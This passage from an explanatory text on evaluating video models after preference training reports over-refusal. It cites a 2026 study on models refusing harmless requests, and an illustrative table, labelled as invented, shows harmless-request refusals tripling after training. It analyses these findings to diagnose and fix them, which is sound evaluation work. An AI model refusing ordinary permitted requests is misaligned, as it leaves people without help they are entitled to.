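A model that ignored the background would refuse both versions equally often and score at most 50. Three of the 12 models scored below 50 and another six between 54 and 59, so most made little use of the background. Some may have missed what it meant, while others may have understood it and refused anyway. Repeating the test with a written description of the background would help distinguish these two causes.

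*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that text models refuse harmless requests because they learn to treat harmless wording in harmful training examples as a reason to refuse. If this also happens with video, a model trained on harmful clips that show knives might refuse to help with a cooking lesson. The remedy would be to add harmless requests about similar scenes, with a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one.

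### A higher score without better use of the video

All the figures in this table are invented. They describe a video model before and after preference training, tested on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and several smaller sets.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the video | 62% | 68% |
| Accuracy without the video | 41% | 47% |
| Accuracy with the video, on the 480 questions neither version answers without it | 40% | 40% |
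| Order of events, original clips | 54% | 57% |
| Order of events, reordered clips with changed answers | 33% | 29% |
| Correct about things that are present | 88% | 70% |
| Correct about things that are absent | 61% | 83% |
| Average length of a description | 90 words | 58 words |
| Single-image accuracy | 71% | 70% |
| Text-only accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Harmful requests refused, harm in the video | 35% | 61% |
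| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 19% |

The headline score rises by six points, and so does the score without the video. These equal gains don't prove that the model's use of the video stayed the same, because when the model guesses more answers correctly, there are fewer questions on which the video can help. The third row therefore includes only the questions that neither version could guess, and accuracy on those doesn't change. The results for reordered clips also suggest that the model now relies more on the usual order of events.

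The model invents fewer things, partly because it answers "no" more often. If half the questions are about things that are present, its share of "yes" answers falls from 64% to 44%. Its shorter descriptions may leave out correct details as well as invented ones, which the developer can check by counting the correct details. The model refuses more harmful requests, which is an improvement, but it also refuses three times as many harmless ones.

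The developer should keep the earlier version and run a content-blind probe on the training pairs. If the probe does well, they should remove the clues it used and retrain with more pairs in which "yes" is correct and more harmless requests that deserve an answer.
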